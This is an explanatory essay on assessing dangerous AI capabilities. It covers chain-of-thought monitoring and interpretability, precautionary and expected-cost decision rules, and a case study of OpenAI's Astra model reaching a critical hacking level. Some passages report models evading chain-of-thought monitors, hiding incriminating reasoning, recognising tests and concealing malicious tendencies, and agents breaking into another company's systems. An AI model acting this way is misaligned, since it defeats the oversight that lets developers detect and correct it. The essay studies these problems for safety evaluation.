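Developers read a model's chain of thought for the same purpose, although this text is not part of the model's internals. A person or another model reads it and judges whether it shows a plan to deceive, cheat or cause harm. This requires no new mathematics and can reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can check whether the text affects the model's answer by editing it, for instance to insert a false conclusion, and seeing whether the answer changes.

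How much of a model's reasoning appears in its text depends on the task. A model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps, because it can't do them all in its layers at once. On easier tasks it may not need to write anything, as the silent arithmetic showed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's audit of that model partly because monitors that read the chain of thought miss reasoning that never reaches the text. It adds that most of the judge models came from the same family as the model they judged, so they could share its blind spots.

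In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere described the chain of thought as valuable for oversight but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI said the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

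These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags relied even partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. METR had said of Sol that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour would worry it for much the same reason.

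New designs could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a "looped" model. Such models generally pass their activations through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before they write anything. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond a model's chain of thought.

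### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a particular dangerous ability. It examines the internals with a method that wrongly reports the ability in 1% of models that lack it. Bayes' rule gives the probability after the search, depending on how often the method finds an ability that is there:

| How often the method finds a real ability | Probability of the ability after a find | Probability after finding nothing |
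|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 19% |
| 50% | 93% | 11% |
| 90% | 96% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 96% | 0.25% |

With the weak method in the first row, finding something raises the probability from 20% to 71%, but finding nothing barely lowers it. A developer can therefore reasonably act on a positive result from a method that misses most things, but can't use that method to clear a model.

Findings from a model's internals still need careful interpretation. The Jacobian lens showed Sonnet 4.5 registering a bug in code it was reading, which is evidence that the model can notice the bug but not that it can exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found the Firefox flaws but almost never turned them into attacks. The evidence for a skill is much stronger if the whole skill appears or disappears when researchers intervene on a mechanism.

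Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Researchers can plant abilities in a model and count how many they find, but planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones. All of these methods also depend on prompts, because activations exist only while the model is processing something. If no prompt triggers an ability, it may leave no trace in the activations. DeepMind's autoencoders did worse when their training hadn't included the model's own chat replies, which suggests that what researchers find depends on the text they feed in.

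A model can also use information that a given tool doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage set in the past and had it predict the next word. It correctly continued in the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. Somebody relying on the lens during the prediction task would have concluded that the model had not registered the tense.

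### A brain scan for models

Amodei argues for relying on interpretability in future. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might tell you something, but you couldn't rely on it, because a deceptive model could say whatever its testers want to hear. If researchers could look inside a model, they might identify all of its dangerous knowledge and block whole classes of jailbreak at once. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, as well as the model's strengths and weaknesses. Developers would repeat the scan after each attempt to fix the problems.

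In 2025 he expected this to work within five to ten years, but AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wanted to speed up the research and give it more time. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team behind the autoencoder results, once agreed that interpretability was the realistic route to reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He points out that the tools make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and that showing something is absent is very hard. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

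One reply to Nanda suggests getting around the last problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Nanda answers that this reconstruction can still carry over information researchers haven't noticed, for instance in the exact values of its features, and that many parts that make sense separately could do something unexpected together. He mainly doubts that anyone can understand 99.9% of a model.

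Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei's goal is to detect most problems by 2027, while Nanda's rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A method that finds 90% of dangerous abilities would meet Amodei's goal but not Nanda's standard. Nanda also limits his claim to current lines of research and to systems far more intelligent than people. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

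The evidence so far supports Nanda's view that developers shouldn't assume a model is safe just because an examination of its internals finds nothing wrong. He would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because it may catch what other methods miss. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move in this direction, from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to work that researchers can test on concrete safety problems.

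A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of an Anthropic audit, reports internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues found concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during some tests. When they removed those concepts and ran the test again, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. Removing the concepts may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so the model may act differently in real use. But the method gives testers a way to look for behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden when a model recognises a test.

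## Acting on precaution when a danger cannot be ruled out

Tests and interpretability can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but neither can prove that it lacks one. A developer who still has doubts after trying both needs a rule for deciding what to do. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that call for protecting against serious harm before anyone has proved that it is likely. The main alternative is to estimate how likely the harm is and weigh that against the downsides of preventing it.

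### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle developed in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Its best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when the environment faces serious or permanent damage, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective ways of preventing it. This is a weak version of the principle because it removes one excuse for delay but does not specify how strong the evidence must be or who has to supply it.

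In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed a stronger version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, leaves out cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In 2002 the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder went further and called for preventing a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not happen. No large AI model could meet that standard, since three million trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of one in a million.

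The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that such rules share one form. If an activity could cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence reaches a certain level, then decision-makers should apply a certain remedy. Anthropic's 2025 policy fits the same scheme:

| Rule | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Cost-effective preventive measures |
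| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, without fully established cause and effect | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | Significant damage to health or the environment | Any risk whose size or nature is uncertain | A ban until science shows that the damage will not occur |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A meaningful increase in risk from a model's abilities | No showing that the model falls sufficiently short of a threshold | Stronger safeguards |

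Anthropic's rule requires about as little evidence as the strong versions of the precautionary principle, but its remedy is far milder, because a company can still sell a model it treats as dangerous. This makes acting on weak evidence easier to justify.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

*Maximin* is a rule for choosing between options by looking only at the worst outcome of each and taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it would be absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, argued in 2006 that it is reasonable under four conditions, the first three of which he took from John Rawls:

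1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about anything they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The threats they are considering are realistic.

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends maximin for AI. He answers writers who say governments should not act on extinction risks that nobody can quantify by arguing that governments already regulate in areas such as climate change and pandemics without exact numbers. He also argues that people can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that researchers build an AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. But the more reliable such estimates become, the less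 Gardiner's first condition holds. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be a mistake if the benefits of AI outweigh the harms, so he hasn't shown that the second condition holds either.

The second condition is also the weak point when the danger is hacking. Defenders could use the same skill to find and fix flaws, so withholding the model deprives them of a valuable tool. Withholding also has a bad worst case, in which attackers get a comparable model elsewhere and defenders have nothing to match it.

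In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues based their case for precaution on *ruin*, a loss that nobody can recover from. Small chances of ruin add up with repetition, as a model's rare failures do. A 1% risk taken a hundred times gives a 63% chance of ruin. They would apply the precautionary principle only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, and they would not accept the risk of such harm for any benefit. They put genetically modified crops in this class but left nuclear power mostly outside it, because its accidents stay local.

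The 63% figure assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If people learned enough each time to halve it, the total would never reach 2%. Many of the dangers developers plan for also fall short of ruin. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Taleb's argument would fit a new pathogen that could kill much of humanity better than it fits most cyberattacks.

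A more modest argument from irreversibility applies to more cases. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision-maker cannot undo one choice and expects to learn more, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own. A company that holds back a model can release it later, but it cannot undo an attack that someone carries out with a released model. This is a reason to wait only if the company will use the time to learn more.

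### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself, because each carries some risk. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe leaves patients exposed to the disease in the meantime. A regulator who blocks nuclear power may increase pollution from coal. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they focus on the risks of something new and overlook the risks of doing without it.

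Manson had made a similar point about rules that apply whenever a catastrophe is possible. With enough imagination, someone can describe how the remedy could also end in catastrophe, and then the rule forbids the remedy too.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic argued in its revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued.

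The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is safe by trying things and correcting small mistakes, so requiring proof of safety before any trial prevents them from ever getting that proof. Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy, later argued for "permissionless innovation," which lets people try anything new unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

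There is good evidence in AI for Wildavsky's view of learning by trial. Players discovered what GPT-3 could do by using it in a fantasy game, and OpenAI learned about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour by watching its own staff use the model. But learning by trial works only if the early mistakes are small and somebody notices them. A thief who uses a model to find a flaw in banking software, for example, has strong reason to hide it.

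In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel replied to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. He requires precautions to be proportional, which for him means consistent and efficient. Consistency means dropping a precaution if the standard of harm and evidence used to justify it would also rule it out. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that remain.

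Suppose a company rejects any option if it can describe a realistic way that option could cause harm. It would reject releasing a strong hacking model to everyone, because criminals could use it. It may also have to reject locking the model away, if attackers are about to get similar tools and defenders need time to patch. Giving the model first to a few vetted defenders might be acceptable. If the company has to reject every option, its threshold is too low, and it has to require stronger evidence or more severe harm before rejecting one.

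This answers Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis, and he accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. It doesn't determine how much evidence the company should demand, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A developer can err by restricting a harmless model (a false alarm) or by leaving a dangerous one unrestricted (a miss). Signal detection theory shows how to balance the two errors.

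Suppose that safe models' scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that dangerous models' scores follow the same curve moved up by *d*. A larger *d* means a test that separates them better. The developer chooses a cutoff and adds safeguards to any model that scores above it. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is:

cutoff = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[ (P(safe) / P(dangerous)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed danger) ]

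Each cost here is the difference between making that mistake and making the right choice. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and a missed danger costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the bracket comes to 4 × 1/1,000, or 0.004. The best cutoff then gives these results:

| Separation *d* | Safe models that get extra safeguards | Dangerous models missed |
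|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all | About 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 96% | About 1 in 12,000 |
| 3 | 63% | About 1 in 2,400 |
| 4 | 27% | About 1 in 2,800 |

With the weakest test, the developer should take the precaution whatever the score. This is close to the Rio rule, because there is no point in waiting for the result if no plausible result would change the decision. Under the same formula, a developer with a weak test should go ahead without waiting for proof of safety if the precaution is burdensome and the danger is unlikely or minor.

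The harm from a wrong decision depends on the precaution. Suppose the developer is considering halting development, and this makes a false alarm a hundred times more harmful. With *d* at 2, the best cutoff would then stop 29% of safe models and miss 7% of dangerous ones. Asking whether a danger calls for precaution therefore makes little sense unless we specify the precaution.

Someone still has to estimate the losses and the starting probability, and people disagree about both. Their disagreement matters more when the test is weaker. When *d* is close to zero, slightly different estimates can lead one person to want no restrictions and another to want a ban. Nobody can add up the losses for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything people will do with it. An ability that no one has foreseen also has no test score to compare with a cutoff.

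### Safeguards without a finding

AI companies have begun to act on this reasoning, although they don't publish numbers for the costs. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which sets stricter measures against catastrophic misuse and theft of the model's parameters. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had not determined whether the model needed these measures. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out the risk of the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

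Anthropic could do this without a long delay because, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had started on the measures while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't require them.

Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High for hacking, again as a precaution.

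### Astra

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, one level below Critical. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

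OpenAI responded by isolating test environments, tightening limits on networks and tools, and better protecting Astra's parameters. Monitors read the chain of thought wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training, and could trigger a security response. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

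This was milder than a literal reading of OpenAI's 2025 rules might suggest. Under those rules, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But in early August OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was at that level, and it was already drawing up stricter controls.

Over the next few weeks, OpenAI looked for better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that came to light between June and August, after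 Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They monitored it for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. It could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. It broke out of the browser's sandbox within 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. The browser attack was a harder test than Anthropic's Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, because that experiment left out the sandbox.

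On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had put at that level.

An outside result complicates this finding. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both results can be right, since the testers may have used different targets and given the model different amounts of help. OpenAI has withheld the product names and detailed configurations while the flaws may remain unpatched, so outsiders can't compare the targets. The threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests OpenAI describes in most detail covered two. There is strong evidence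 that Astra was much more dangerous than its predecessor, but deciding that it had met this threshold took some judgement.

### The terms of release

OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, which came out on 3 September. The public version blocks exploit creation but supports defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers first got access to the advanced hacking abilities. Access was then to widen through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for verified defenders. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to use it.

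With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check that a flaw is real. Daybreak Blue access raised that to 92%. For requests to simulate an attack for testing, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests.

Astra has several layers of protection. On a set of prompts designed to trick earlier models into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. It also monitors nearly all use of Astra with tools for signs that the model itself is exceeding its instructions, and can stop the task. The monitor runs alongside the model and does not approve each step in advance, so OpenAI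 warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes.

### What the rule cost

Astra came out just under four weeks after the August announcement, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much sooner it would otherwise have been released. OpenAI also paused some training that month after the Hugging Face incident, when its agents broke into another company's systems, so precaution about Astra explains only part of the delay.

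Some of the later burden falls on OpenAI, which says that monitoring Astra takes significant computing power. One part of its automated search for ways around the safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. OpenAI also expected users to face more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that the system may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

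The restrictions probably hurt defenders outside the programme most. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that they will prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their weaknesses. Sunstein would count every flaw that stays open because of the restrictions as a harm caused by the precaution, and no one has published an estimate of how many there are. Daybreak Blue reduces this harm without opening the model to everyone, which is roughly what Steel's test of efficiency would require. How well it works depends on how quickly OpenAI can check people and let them in.

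### What would have shown it wrong

OpenAI's August decision could have been a false alarm. If Astra had repeatedly failed against hardened browsers and operating systems, even with expert elicitation and plenty of time, the company would have had grounds to treat it as High. But in the August announcement, OpenAI didn't specify a result that would lift the restrictions. Because any test result is a lower bound on ability, OpenAI could have kept saying it couldn't rule out the danger.

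As a precaution, OpenAI still treats its newest model, Astra, as High capability in biology, more than a year after ChatGPT agent. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests. On one of those three, it answered 63% of the questions correctly against a warning level of 80%, and exceeded that level only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is cautious, since a model may be able to answer questions it refuses, but it also means that training a model to refuse more can make it look more dangerous. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests may have become too easy to be useful. It says that laboratory studies of whether the model really helps people do the work might change its mind.

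Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the stricter measures for Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Developers could make this option more credible by setting a deadline for the next test and stating beforehand which result would end the precaution. They could also publish how often later evidence confirmed a "cannot rule out" classification. If every new model received this classification and none ever lost it, the classification would no longer depend on evidence about the model.

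Astra's classification was confirmed within a month, though by the same company that made it. This doesn't settle whether the restrictions did more good than harm, because nobody can observe the attacks that an unrestricted Astra would have made possible. A controlled trial could get closer to an answer by giving one group of skilled testers the unrestricted model and another group the best tools attackers already have, then comparing how many hardened systems each group breaks into.

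## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe by probability and cost

A developer that can't rule out a danger can still ask how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The *expected cost* of a danger is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens, so a 1% chance of losing $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion. A precaution is worth taking if it lowers the expected cost by more than the precaution costs.

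Here is an invented case. A company could delay a model for a few months at a cost of $1 billion. Releasing it now might lead to attacks that do $500 billion of damage, and a delay would give defenders time to prevent half of that. If *p* is the chance of the attacks, the delay pays when

p × 0.5 × $500 billion > $1 billion

or in other words when *p* is above 0.4%. The company doesn't have to know *p* exactly. If its advisers' estimates run from 2% to 20%, they can stop arguing, because all of them should want the delay.

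The break-even point depends just as much on the other numbers. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay may prevent only 2% of the damage, which raises the break-even point to 10%. The break-even point also depends on whose losses are counted. If the delay would prevent half the damage but the company would have to pay for only a fiftieth of it, the delay is in the company's own interest only when *p* is above 20%.

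The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how much a test is worth. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. The average is 0.29%, so the company would release the model. A test that revealed the true figure would have a 10% chance of leading the company to delay instead, which would cost $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected damage. The test is therefore worth up to $400 million.

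### From capability to damage, step by step

Nobody has long records of how often powerful models cause disasters, so *p* has to come from somewhere else. *Probabilistic risk assessment* breaks a harm into steps, estimates the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies. With invented numbers, a chain for hacking might look like this:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Groups that try to use the model for a major attack in a year | 200 |
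| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 5% |
| Chance that a group that gets past them builds a working attack | 10% |
| Chance that a working attack does $500 billion of damage | 2% |

Multiplying these gives about a 2% chance per year. To find the risk the model adds, the analyst also has to subtract the attacks the same groups would have managed without it. A developer can get evidence for the two middle rows from its own tests, but for the others it needs to know about criminals and computer networks.

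Errors multiply too, so if each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of nine is more typical, but the true chance would still be anywhere between 0.2% and 18%. The chain also gives zero probability to any route to disaster that nobody thought of.

Experts usually estimate the figures that nobody can measure. In the Delphi method, the standard procedure, they make separate estimates and give their reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' views, and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that this typically takes three to four months. Only four weeks passed between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its release. An assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

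Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with language models playing different specialists. Panels of five predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three hacking benchmarks, given the scores of other agents. With two leading models, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average. But the panels were overconfident, since their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. Predicting one benchmark score from others is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do, and nobody can directly check predictions about criminals.

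The researchers also compared their panels with human experts who had estimated the risks of AI-assisted malware and ransomware, and the two groups agreed on most quantities. Some disagreement about risk comes from interpreting the question differently. In the ransomware study, the researchers traced one systematic gap to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent once they reworded it.

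### How far the experts disagree

Estimates of the worst outcomes from AI vary widely. Shulman and Thornley collect several in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it ends in disaster. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate was above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was 5%. Professional forecasters have been less worried. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

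These figures cover different events and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Shulman and Thornley also warn that researchers' answers in an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that such estimates may stay uncertain by orders of magnitude even after much more research.

The result also depends on how the estimates are combined. If half of a company's advisers put the probability at 0.1% and half put it at 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1%. Expected-cost calculations normally use the ordinary average, so the most worried advisers have the most influence.

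### The economic case for spending heavily on small risks

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimate of 10% for AI with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

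American government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that price, cutting the 1% risk by a tenth would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. The result depends heavily on Ord's estimates, but even if they were ten times too high, the same proportional cut would still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The economist Charles Jones (2025) asks the question for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At the agencies' price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

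His model lets people choose between spending money on themselves and spending it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, *x* is the amount spent and α is how well the spending works. In his main case, the risk is 1%, people have ten years to reduce it, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if future generations are given no weight.

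Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it. If the risk in his main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level would be zero. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the right amount is at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

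The least reliable number is α, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces extinction risk. Jones tests a wide range of values, but he chose that range, and his choice affects how often the model's optimal spending is zero. His conclusion that society should probably spend much more than it does now is better supported than any particular percentage.

But cost-benefit analysis doesn't always favour caution about AI. In an earlier paper on whether to develop AI at all, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. The calculation gives people saved from disease the same weight as people who might die in a catastrophe.

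### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

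If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong is also one in 1,000, the second term is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

One in 1,000 may be generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. They divide mistakes into three kinds:

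- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats it from within.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but had left out reactions involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

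When a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, extra uncertainty should raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For middling probabilities, it could as easily lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the revised estimate would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

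The correction hardly affects an estimate that is already high. An adviser who says 10% might have to say 10.001%. For AI, it therefore matters most when a developer claims that a model is extremely safe. If the developer used a method for estimating rare failures and got one in a billion, the chance that real users behave differently from the test cases would almost certainly matter more than the estimate.

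A developer can reduce the error term by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that the first bomb would not get hot enough. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the scientists could not rule out ignition before the first test in July 1945, because nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei react.

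Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists set out the calculations. A reaction can spread only if it heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation, and they found that the losses were always larger. Where they were unsure, they deliberately assumed the more dangerous case. They also admitted that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and called for further work.

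The report contains no probability. But Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that it had turned out slightly lower. (In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe answered that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

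Compton's limit is still interesting because it shows how much risk he would accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. If the calculations had a one-in-1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of ignition given such a mistake had to be below 0.3% to stay within his limit. The Castle Bravo error is a reason not to assume that bomb physicists made serious mistakes much less often than that. But most mistakes in the calculation would not have made the atmosphere flammable, because the energy losses would still have exceeded the gains.

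Stopping also seemed dangerous. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says that Compton and Robert Oppenheimer pressed ahead because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so that reason for risking catastrophe no longer applied.

### Strangelets and black holes

Around 2000, some people worried that the RHIC particle collider at Brookhaven might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt this. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or making stars explode at an unusual rate.

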